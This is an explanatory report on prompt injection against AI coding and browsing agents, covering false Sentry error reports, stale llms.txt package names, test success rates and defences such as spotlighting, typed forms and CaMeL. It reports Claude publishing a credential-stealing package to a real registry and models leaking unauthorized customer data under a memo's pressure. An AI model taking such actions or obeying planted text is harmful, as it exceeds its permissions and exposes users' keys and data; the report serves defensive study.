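Smaller developers may not own a range of IP addresses that sites recognize. They also have a reason to disguise their agents, since 61 percent of the refusals disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which carry cryptographic proof of who operates the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a draft standard for such requests.

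Signed requests would help agents get access, but they would not show users whether a site had sent the agent the same page it shows people. A site that can identify agents with certainty could even tailor pages to them more reliably. To detect such differences, Chen and colleagues suggest that companies whose AI answers questions from the web also fetch each page while posing as an ordinary browser, and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This is a good check, but it would, awkwardly, require an honest agent to disguise some of its visits.

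### Can people inspect what agents read?

These studies give limited support to the fear of a web that people cannot inspect. Text sent only to agents was rare on popular sites, and most of what agents received was also available to people. Lane needed only an afternoon and a standard command-line tool to work out how Time served its ads. Anyone can read the hidden text on GitHub by opening the raw version. However, either check requires some technical skill and a reason to be suspicious, and an agent's finished answer may not give its user that reason.

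The web study would also miss many of the cases that worry people most. Malicious sites are unlikely to be among the most popular. The researchers also sampled less popular sites, but they visited at most three pages on each. They could not send requests from a vendor's own addresses, so they would mostly miss pages that a site reserves for verified agents. Their method compares only text, so it would also miss changed images.

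The low numbers may also rise. Time's ads were only a few months old when Chen and colleagues made their measurements, and hidden coordination on GitHub had grown fivefold in four months. Publishers have a commercial reason to write for agents, and developers save tokens by sending agents less text. Agent tools could make the differences easier to notice by letting people open the exact text the model received and marking the parts an ordinary page would not display.

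## How can the output of a tool turn an agent against its user?

A tool's output can turn an agent against its user when someone else has written part of it and the model treats that text as an instruction. In June 2026, security researchers used false error reports to get agents at more than a hundred organizations to run test code. In tests, stronger models resist most, but not all, of the hostile text they read. Confirmed malicious cases outside tests are still rare, although attempts are probably increasing.

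### Why models confuse data with instructions

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only special markers separate a tool's output from the user's request in an agent's context. The model processes both in the same way, so a stranger's instruction in the output can influence its next step just as the user's does. Training can make the model less likely to obey the stranger, but does not guarantee that it won't. A conventional database, by contrast, lets a program submit a search term separately from the command, and the database never runs the term as a command.

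Agents also can't ignore every instruction they find in a tool's output. Someone who asks an agent to set up a project expects it to read and follow the setup guide. Whether the agent should follow a particular instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the instruction itself.

A chatbot that obeys a hostile instruction may give its user a false answer, but an agent may delete a file, send an email or install a program before anyone reads its reply. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), the possible damage depends entirely on the agent's access and privileges. The report therefore treats prompt injection as a problem with how systems are set up, while Tenet Security, the company behind the false error reports, calls it a limitation of the models. Both are partly right, because the model's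 weakness makes the attack possible and the setup determines how much harm it can do.

### When a tool gives advice

An attacker's instruction is harder to notice as advice on fixing an error in an error message than as, say, a request in a calendar entry to email a stranger. Tool developers now deliberately include such advice in error messages because it helps agents finish more tasks. An agent that follows the advice is usually doing its job, and it can't tell from the wording who supplied it. In a test that involved no attacker, Lian and colleagues found that most of their models followed advice even when it accompanied a refusal.

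The invented backup tool has a field called `next_step`, which contains an instruction for the agent to ask the account owner for a permission. This is fairly safe as long as the tool's developer wrote the text. If the tool instead filled the field from a backup's description, which other people could edit, the output would have the same structure, because structured output usually labels what a value is for but not who wrote it.

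Hostile code can also be several steps away from the action the agent considers. Falcon Internet quotes 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security program, on an attack that began with an ordinary-looking error. 0DIN wrote that Claude Code "decided to fix an error" and never decided to give an attacker access. A check that only tests whether each step fits the user's request could easily approve the fix.

### False error reports in Sentry

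Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. When a page fails in a visitor's browser, the browser sends the report, so the website's public code has to include the key for sending reports. The key does not let anyone read reports, but anyone who finds it can send a false one.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) showed that a false error report can make a coding agent run an outsider's code. Developers can connect a coding agent to Sentry through an MCP server and ask it to fix unresolved errors. Tenet sent false reports containing a supposed fix, formatted like Sentry's own guidance. Agents including Claude Code and Cursor followed it and ran Tenet's test code with the developer's permissions. Malicious code run this way could have reached cloud keys, access tokens and the addresses of private code repositories. According to The Next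 Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the code even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

According to Tenet's post, more than 100 agents acted on the false reports, and 2,388 organizations were exposed, meaning that their public keys would have accepted a false report. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) wrongly says that agents were hijacked "across 2,388 organizations". Some of those organizations may not use coding agents, or may not have connected one to Sentry.

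The success rate of 85 percent is harder to interpret because sources disagree about what was counted. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against over 100 organizations and succeeded 85 percent of the time, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* and Tenet's own post give about 100 as the number of successes. In either case, the rate comes from Tenet's tests, and a real attacker would also need a developer to ask an agent about the false report before someone deleted it.

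Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its conclusion that only a check "at the agent's runtime" can catch the attack favors such products. It also exaggerates by calling the attack invisible to every security control. A harness that required approval before installing software would have shown the developer the command, and a sandbox could have kept the code away from the keys. But Anthropic's testers approved about six in seven dangerous commands, so an approval prompt alone might not have helped much.

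Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string. This does little against an attacker who words the report differently. Sentry has a point, since it can't verify reports from browsers it doesn't control, and The Next Web notes that support tickets and documentation carry the same risk. But Sentry could change how its MCP server presents text from outsiders, which it returned in a form that looked like the company's advice.

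The attack required an agent that could run commands and that read text an outsider could write. An agent that could only read Sentry might have passed on bad advice, but the developer would have had to act on it. The false report would never have reached an agent that read only its own team's files, even if that agent had a shell. Many coding agents both read outside text and run commands, because developers want the same agent to find the cause of an error and repair it.

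An outsider's text can also reach an agent without an MCP server, through code the agent is reviewing. The *Exploit Brief* from the AI Now Institute, a research organization that does not sell security products, describes a proof of concept against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents were checking another party's code for security problems, and hostile text spread through that code led them to run an attacker's commands. Both agents were in modes that approve actions automatically, and the automated check did not stop the attack. The proof of concept does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

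### Outdated instructions in llms.txt

An agent can also run hostile code when nobody has written a hostile instruction. An `llms.txt` file often includes instructions for agents to install a particular software package. If the package's name is misspelled in the file, or the package no longer exists, a stranger may be able to register that name and publish a different program under it. The same can happen with a web address after its owner lets it expire.

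The security startup Pandex looked for such references on the websites of defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, it checked 8,565 files and found 237 references to packages that were missing, misspelled, hosted elsewhere or otherwise out of date. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes an account that gives 8,265 files from a scan of 6,214 domains. In that account, 120 sites, about 2 percent, had files that pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain, which someone else could claim. One of the two file totals is probably a typing error, but the figures of 237 and 120 can both be right because the first counts references and the second counts sites.

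The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came after four minutes, and one from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour. A few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, among them Claude, Codex and Hermes.

Some of the contacts may have come from automatic scanners. Sophos' *When AI Doesn't Know the Target Is Real* describes an incident in which Claude, working in a test environment, published a malicious package on a real public registry under an unregistered name mentioned in a document. Fifteen real systems downloaded it in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to analyze them. The code stole credentials there and used them to move through the company's network. Scanners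 can therefore install new packages even if nobody is following outdated instructions.

Pandex's records of the installing programs are better evidence than the number of contacts because they identify coding agents. The records alone don't show that an agent had read an `llms.txt` file, since the same outdated command may also appear in ordinary documentation. Most `llms.txt` files probably mislead nobody. Common Crawl cites an Ahrefs study of 137,210 domains, in which 28 percent published an `llms.txt` file and 97 percent of those files were never requested.

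Alon Hertz, one of the Pandex researchers, distinguishes this problem from prompt injection. The instruction can be harmless and come from the company's own documentation, and it becomes dangerous only when someone else claims the package or domain. A filter that looks for hostile text would therefore not flag the file.

Outdated installation commands were a risk before agents existed, but a person has more chances to notice the problem. They may see that the page is years old or that a stranger published the package yesterday. An agent could check these things too, but according to Hertz, "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth", and the people supervising them don't question the documents either. An agent can also install the package within seconds of reading its name.

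Mistakes may also last longer in files that people rarely open than in ordinary guides, whose readers complain when a command stops working. Webhosting.today's *The File Nobody Watches* (2026) found that 110 of 589 hosting-industry domains published an `llms.txt` file. Website plugins had generated 28 of these automatically, so perhaps nobody at those companies had ever read them. None of the 110 files had a signature or checksum to reveal tampering. A signature would not have solved Pandex's problem, however, because the company would have signed the outdated command too.

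### How often attacks succeed in tests

Hofer and colleagues measured success with AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, banking, travel and messaging. They created 80 pairs, each combining a legitimate task with an attacker's goal, and placed hostile text where an outsider's words would naturally appear. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

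The better of two automated methods for writing the text succeeded in 45.2 percent of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its average success rate against GPT-5 was about 5 percent, but rose to 30 percent when the attacker had four attempts. The four-attempt rate matters because someone who can send one false report or email can usually send several.

Text written to fool small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker needs to test against the target model. This is a modest obstacle for commercial models, because anyone can buy access to them. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Most of the models that Nakibly and Babo tested resisted the attacks found on GitHub, but nobody had adapted those attacks to the models.

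Tenet's 85 percent is far above GPT-5's 5 percent, perhaps partly because AgentDojo's hostile text typically asks for something unrelated to the user's request, whereas Tenet's false report offered the help the developer wanted. The agents and methods also differed, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation.

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested hostile text that fits the task. Five models had to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. They could see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but were not authorized to include these details in the tool call. In most sessions, a memo claimed that the details were required, for example for an audit. The researchers varied how forceful this claim was and how strictly the rules protected the data, and counted the sessions in which a model copied at least one detail into its tool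 call.

| Rule the model received | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 67% |
| Share as little as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 60% |
| Do not send these four details | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 47% |
| Do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo claims | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 27% |

Stricter rules steadily reduced disclosure by the DeepSeek models and made almost no difference to the Claude models as a group. A written rule that works well with one model may therefore fail with another. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 20.8 to 75 percent, but they are rough because each model had only 24 sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, but it produced a usable tool call in only 14 of its 24 sessions and disclosed data in five of those 14, or 36 percent.

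The study used no real data, and the researchers captured the tool calls without sending them anywhere. They also put the memo and the rules into one prompt instead of returning the memo from a tool. The study is therefore better evidence that models yield to claims of necessity than it is of how often real agents leak data.

The agent needed only access to private information and a tool that could send it to someone, so removing its shell would not have prevented these disclosures. The user might not notice them, because many applications show the agent's reply but not the arguments of its tool calls, and logs may omit the arguments too.

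### How often attacks happen outside tests

The long malicious prompts that Check Point's filters detected made up nearly 1 percent of the prompts they examined in May 2026, about five times the share in March. The rate for short malicious prompts stayed about the same. Long prompts are more likely to include web pages, documents and other material that agents read, so Check Point Research considers the rise consistent with more prompt injection through that material.

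These figures count what a filter flagged, not attacks that succeeded. When attacks are rare, false alarms can make up much of the total, as they did in the phrase search on GitHub. Customers may also have started sending more long documents through the filters, which could change the detection rate even if attackers' behavior did not. Check Point also sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting an increase.

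The report also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found roughly 15,300 texts intended to influence AI systems, or about 13 per million. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that visitors do not see. Some were meant to make an AI system malfunction, while others came from marketers and website owners who wanted it to describe a product favorably. Microsoft found 50 cases in which 31 companies had used links labeled "Summarize with AI" to make an assistant remember them as a trusted source.

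There is much less evidence of more serious attempts. Other research cited in the report confirmed ten cases on the web aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing keys. According to a summary by Check Point, Google's researchers scanned the public web and found a growing number of attempts, but little sophistication. Pandex found one reference in an `llms.txt` file that already led to real malware. These cases show that someone had prepared an attack, but not that it had worked on an agent.

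Check Point nevertheless writes that these attacks have moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use". That fairly describes attempts to influence AI systems, but the evidence does not show that theft or sabotage routinely succeeds. Successful attacks could easily go unreported, because an agent that obeys hostile text uses its normal tools and the user's permissions. An investigator would see an authorized command, and might need to see the text the agent had read to discover that the instruction came from an attacker.

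## Which design choices protect agents from hostile text, and at what cost?

Keeping outsiders' text away from the model that chooses actions protects agents best. It also limits what agents can do the most, because they often need that text for their work. Labelling or scanning the text limits them much less but stops fewer attacks. In 2026, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence found no defence that kept agents both safe and fully useful.

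### One error report, field by field

Suppose an online shop collects error reports from its visitors' browsers, and a coding agent receives this one:

```
{
  "report_id": 48213,
  "date": "2026-12-05",
  "kind": "missing_value",
  "page_crashed": true,
  "line": 212,
  "message": "No currency set after the customer switched country."
}
```

As in the Sentry case, an attacker may control all six values. But if the service checks each value, the attacker can do little with the first five. A line number must be a whole number, a date must be a real date, and the kind of error must come from a fixed list. None of these can contain a sentence of instructions. The attacker can still lie, for example by sending the agent to a line where nothing is wrong.

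The message field accepts any text, so it can contain an instruction. The agent also needs this field most, because no other part of the report shows that the fault appears when a customer switches country.

Limiting what a field may contain and rejecting everything else protects the agent. Putting the report in JSON does not, because the model reads the whole report as text and can follow an instruction inside quotation marks as easily as one outside them. JSON's rules let a program work out where the message begins and ends, so the program won't mistake part of it for another field. In the successful attacks that Hofer and colleagues print as examples, the hostile text was inside a named field of a calendar entry.

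*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on this principle. In each, a model that cannot act reads the untrusted text and fills in a form. The form accepts only numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list. A second model, which can act, receives the form but not the text. Any list in the form has a maximum length, because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence.

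For the bug-fixing agent, the form contains the category of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning model that sees only the form and the code writes three plans. A model that has read the bug report then chooses one plan and returns only its number.

| Agent | Tasks completed without → with the form (%) | Attacks that succeeded without → with the form (%) |
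|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8 → 22.4 | 31.7 → 0 |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0 → 91.0 | 63.0 → 0 |
| Fixing bugs | 68.3 → 45.0 | 98.9 → 0 |

The shopping agent needed only two scores from each product review, and the scheduling agent needed only a list of times, so neither performed worse. The bug-fixing agent made about a third fewer repairs, because a bug description in ordinary language often explains what is wrong.

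More cleverly worded instructions would not change the zeros, because the form cannot hold instructions. But the zeros do not cover false information, such as a wrong line number, which Jacob and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Their form for bugs took considerable testing to design, and developers would need a new one for each new kind of task.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method in which a model specifies, before each tool call, what data the call should return and in what format, so forms don't have to be designed in advance. After the call, the model extracts only that data. An agent looking up someone's email address would therefore not receive the comments stored in the same contact record.

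Longer text, such as an email to summarize, still has to reach the agent. Yu and colleagues first show such text to a model and see whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they have the model remove the part responsible. With both steps, fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeeded, but they tested only three standard attacks, none adapted to this defence. The model that removes the hostile text also has to read it, so the method offers less certainty than a fixed form.

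### Labels of origin and cleaned text

A tool can also return the message unchanged with a label giving its source, such as `"message_source": "visitor, unverified"`. The service or the harness has to add the label, because an attacker could forge one inside the message. In a common version called spotlighting, the harness marks all outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.

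A label is useful because the right response to a text depends on what its author is entitled to decide. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a job applicant, who may describe their qualifications but may not instruct an agent to hire them. Similarly, a visitor to the shop may report what went wrong but may not decide what software the developer installs.

The researchers used this rule to turn three existing tests of agents into tests of prompt injection, with 183 attacks in all. For each attack, a language model with access to a description of the defence refined the hostile text over up to 12 rounds. The table shows results for agents running on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

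| Defence | Personal assistant (AppWorld) | Customer service (VitaBench) | Command line (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Spotlighting | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
| Repeating the user's request after tool results | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |
| PromptArmor, which scans tool results | 35.4 / 78.0 | 43.5 / 90.5 | 35.6 / 82.2 |
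| CaMeL, which separates reading from acting | 0.0 / 33.7 | Could not run | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Spotlighting at least halved successful attacks in the first two settings, with little loss of usefulness and 9 to 14 percent more tokens. On the command line, it stopped only three of the 20 attacks that had succeeded without it. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested spotlighting on open-ended tasks and found that it reduced successful attacks only slightly. Labels are worth adding because they add little overhead, but they should not be the only defence, since the model can still follow instructions in labelled text.

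Labels can also corrupt data. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to edit file number 3. Spotlighting had added its marker to the number, the agent passed the altered number to the file tool, and the tool found no such file. Leaving file numbers unmarked fixed the problem.

Other defences remove text before the agent reads it. Removing HTML comments stopped all the hidden attacks found on GitHub, but would not change a visible error message. Some programs therefore try to remove anything that looks like an instruction. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, such a program misclassified "Help" as a command and shortened the title "Help me" to "me". It might also remove repair advice that a tool's developer had put in an error message.

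### Scanning and checking in the harness

A scanner examines each tool result before the agent reads it. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove suspicious text, stopped few of the adapted attacks in the table above. It did better in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), where it cut the attack success rate from 17.5 to 7.5 percent and the agent still completed 90 percent of its tasks. A smaller detector, DeBERTa, let through just as many attacks, but the agent using it completed only 40 percent of its tasks. *AgentDyn* likewise found that two detectors blocked so much harmless text that agents became much less useful.

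Error reports are particularly difficult for scanners because hostile repair advice can look just like genuine advice. A scanner therefore has to either block useful advice or let some attacks through.

Claude Code's auto mode combines a scanner with the action check described earlier. When the scanner finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context instead of removing the text, so a false alarm does less damage. To succeed, an attacker has to mislead the agent despite any warning and make it choose an action that looks authorized.

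The action check doesn't receive tool output, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a tool's reply from one the agent made up. In Anthropic's tests, the check missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Later, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

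### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or stolen credentials. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

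Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results, but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned to one model often fail on others, so these figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. They also found that attacks carried over best to models of the same family, so using attacks tuned to a Claude model did not obviously favour Claude.

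The zero is also weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no checks. Auto-review had a more visible effect, since 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, about 4 percent of all possible attacks could still work. The test did not include the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Both companies have since released newer models.

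Later independent results are less reassuring. Twenty days after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. In November, Wang and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 more than 20 percent of the time on the personal assistant tasks. That test did not use Claude Code or auto mode, but it suggests that the model itself resists attacks written for it much less well than the 0.09 percent figure implies.

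### Separating reading from acting

Scanners and well-trained models make attacks less likely to succeed, but cannot rule them out. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this rule to varying degrees:

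- *Action selector.* The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- *Plan, then execute.* The model decides on all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. What it reads can change the contents of a call but cannot add one.
- *Map-reduce.* A separate model reads each document and returns something limited, such as yes or no. Another program or model combines the answers.
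- *Dual LLM.* One model has tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools, and stores its results in variables that the first can use without seeing their contents.
- *Code, then execute.* The model writes a program for the whole task, which may call tools and use other models to process untrusted text.
- *Context minimization.* The system removes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it, so that it cannot influence later steps.

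CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. Suppose the shop's developer asks for a summary of the day's errors to go to the web team. A model that sees only this request might write:

```
reports = get_error_reports(date="2026-12-05")
summary = reading_model("Summarize these errors", reports)
send_email(to="web-team@example.com", body=summary)
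```

A separate program, the interpreter, then runs these lines. A hostile message in one of the reports could make the summary false, but it could not add a tool call or change the recipient. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter also labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy could, for example, forbid sending email to any address that came from an error report. Ordinary code enforces these labels, so unlike spotlighting's labels, they do not rely on a model to follow them.

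The same design works badly if the developer asks the agent to fix the newest error. The model would have to write the program before anyone had read the error report, without knowing which file was faulty or what was wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent also keeps information from the agent. A model without tools would turn outside documentation into strictly formatted descriptions of functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters, so the coding agent would never see the documentation's explanations or examples.

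One partial solution is to plan for many possibilities in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate ordinary screens. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo, a simpler test. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

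An attacker could not add steps to these plans, but could make the agent take the wrong branch. For example, if the plan tells the agent to close any cookie notice, an advertisement could imitate one. As with a false line number in the error report, the value is of a permitted kind but untrue.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses FIDES, a similar system whose designers considered letting true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list through to the planning model, because such values can have only limited influence. If the list contains 20 kinds of error, for example, an attacker can choose among 20 outcomes. That is acceptable if each outcome leads to a harmless next step, but not if one makes the agent delete something.

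CaMeL also depends on well-documented tools. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its structure, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the code for handling that output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a full description of the returned fields to every tool in its tests. Companies that document structured output for agents are, perhaps unintentionally, making this defence easier to adopt.

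### How much usefulness the defences cost

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in most of these tests, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. In the MetaPI table, it completed 33.7 percent of the personal assistant tasks, compared with 82.5 percent without a defence, and none of the command-line tasks. Its attack rates were zero partly because the attacks were difficult to deliver to it. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 30 percent instead of 80 percent and used nearly five times as many tokens.

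Defences can also slow agents down. In *ToolFence* (2026), a task took 6.3 seconds on average without a defence, 9.5 with PromptArmor and 81.7 with CaMeL, which calls language models repeatedly while it writes and runs its program. The delay would matter much more when a person is waiting for an answer than when an agent is working overnight.

The same idea may work with fewer tokens. *CapLite* (2026) tested several defences on 15 models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. The paper's own system let through no attacks, used 17,100 tokens per task, and was about as useful as CaMeL. Progent, a less strict defence, completed 40.6 percent of tasks under attack, about 12 percentage points more than either CaMeL or the paper's system, but let through 676 attacks.

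Separation is also hard to add to an agent that works mainly through a shell. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to shell commands, and neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks. The Progent adaptation also cut the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. The paper limits these results to its own adaptations of the two systems.

Chen and colleagues found that combining several defences can make an agent almost useless. They compared 65 single defences and combinations with an undefended agent, which completed 80 percent of its tasks and against which 13.3 percent of attacks succeeded. One combination of four defences stopped every attack in the standard test, but the agent completed only 5 percent of its tasks.

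Most of the failures came from interactions between the defences. For example, one defence might remove information that another needed to approve an action. In a revised setup where cleaned text kept a record of its source, the agent completed 35 percent of its tasks and still resisted every standard attack.

A lighter pair of defences did much better. It put delimiters around outside text and gave the agent only the tools its task seemed to need, a form of least privilege. The agent completed 77.5 percent of its tasks and used 40 percent fewer tokens than with no defence, and 0.4 percent of the standard attacks succeeded. When the researchers tailored attacks to each combination of defences, the success rate was 8 percent against both the pair and the set of four. The additional defences therefore made the agent much less useful without making it safer from tailored attacks.

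The jump from 0.4 to 8 percent is consistent with *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed sets of attacks often make defences look much better than they are. The lighter pair may also do less well outside AgentDojo, where the tools a task needs are fairly easy to predict. Agents whose tools had been chosen in advance completed none of *AgentDyn*'s fully open-ended tasks.

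Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs. For the online shop, an agent that counts and sorts error reports could work almost as well with only the five restricted fields. An agent that repairs the faults also needs the message, so it would be safer in a sandbox with no keys and no way to publish its changes.
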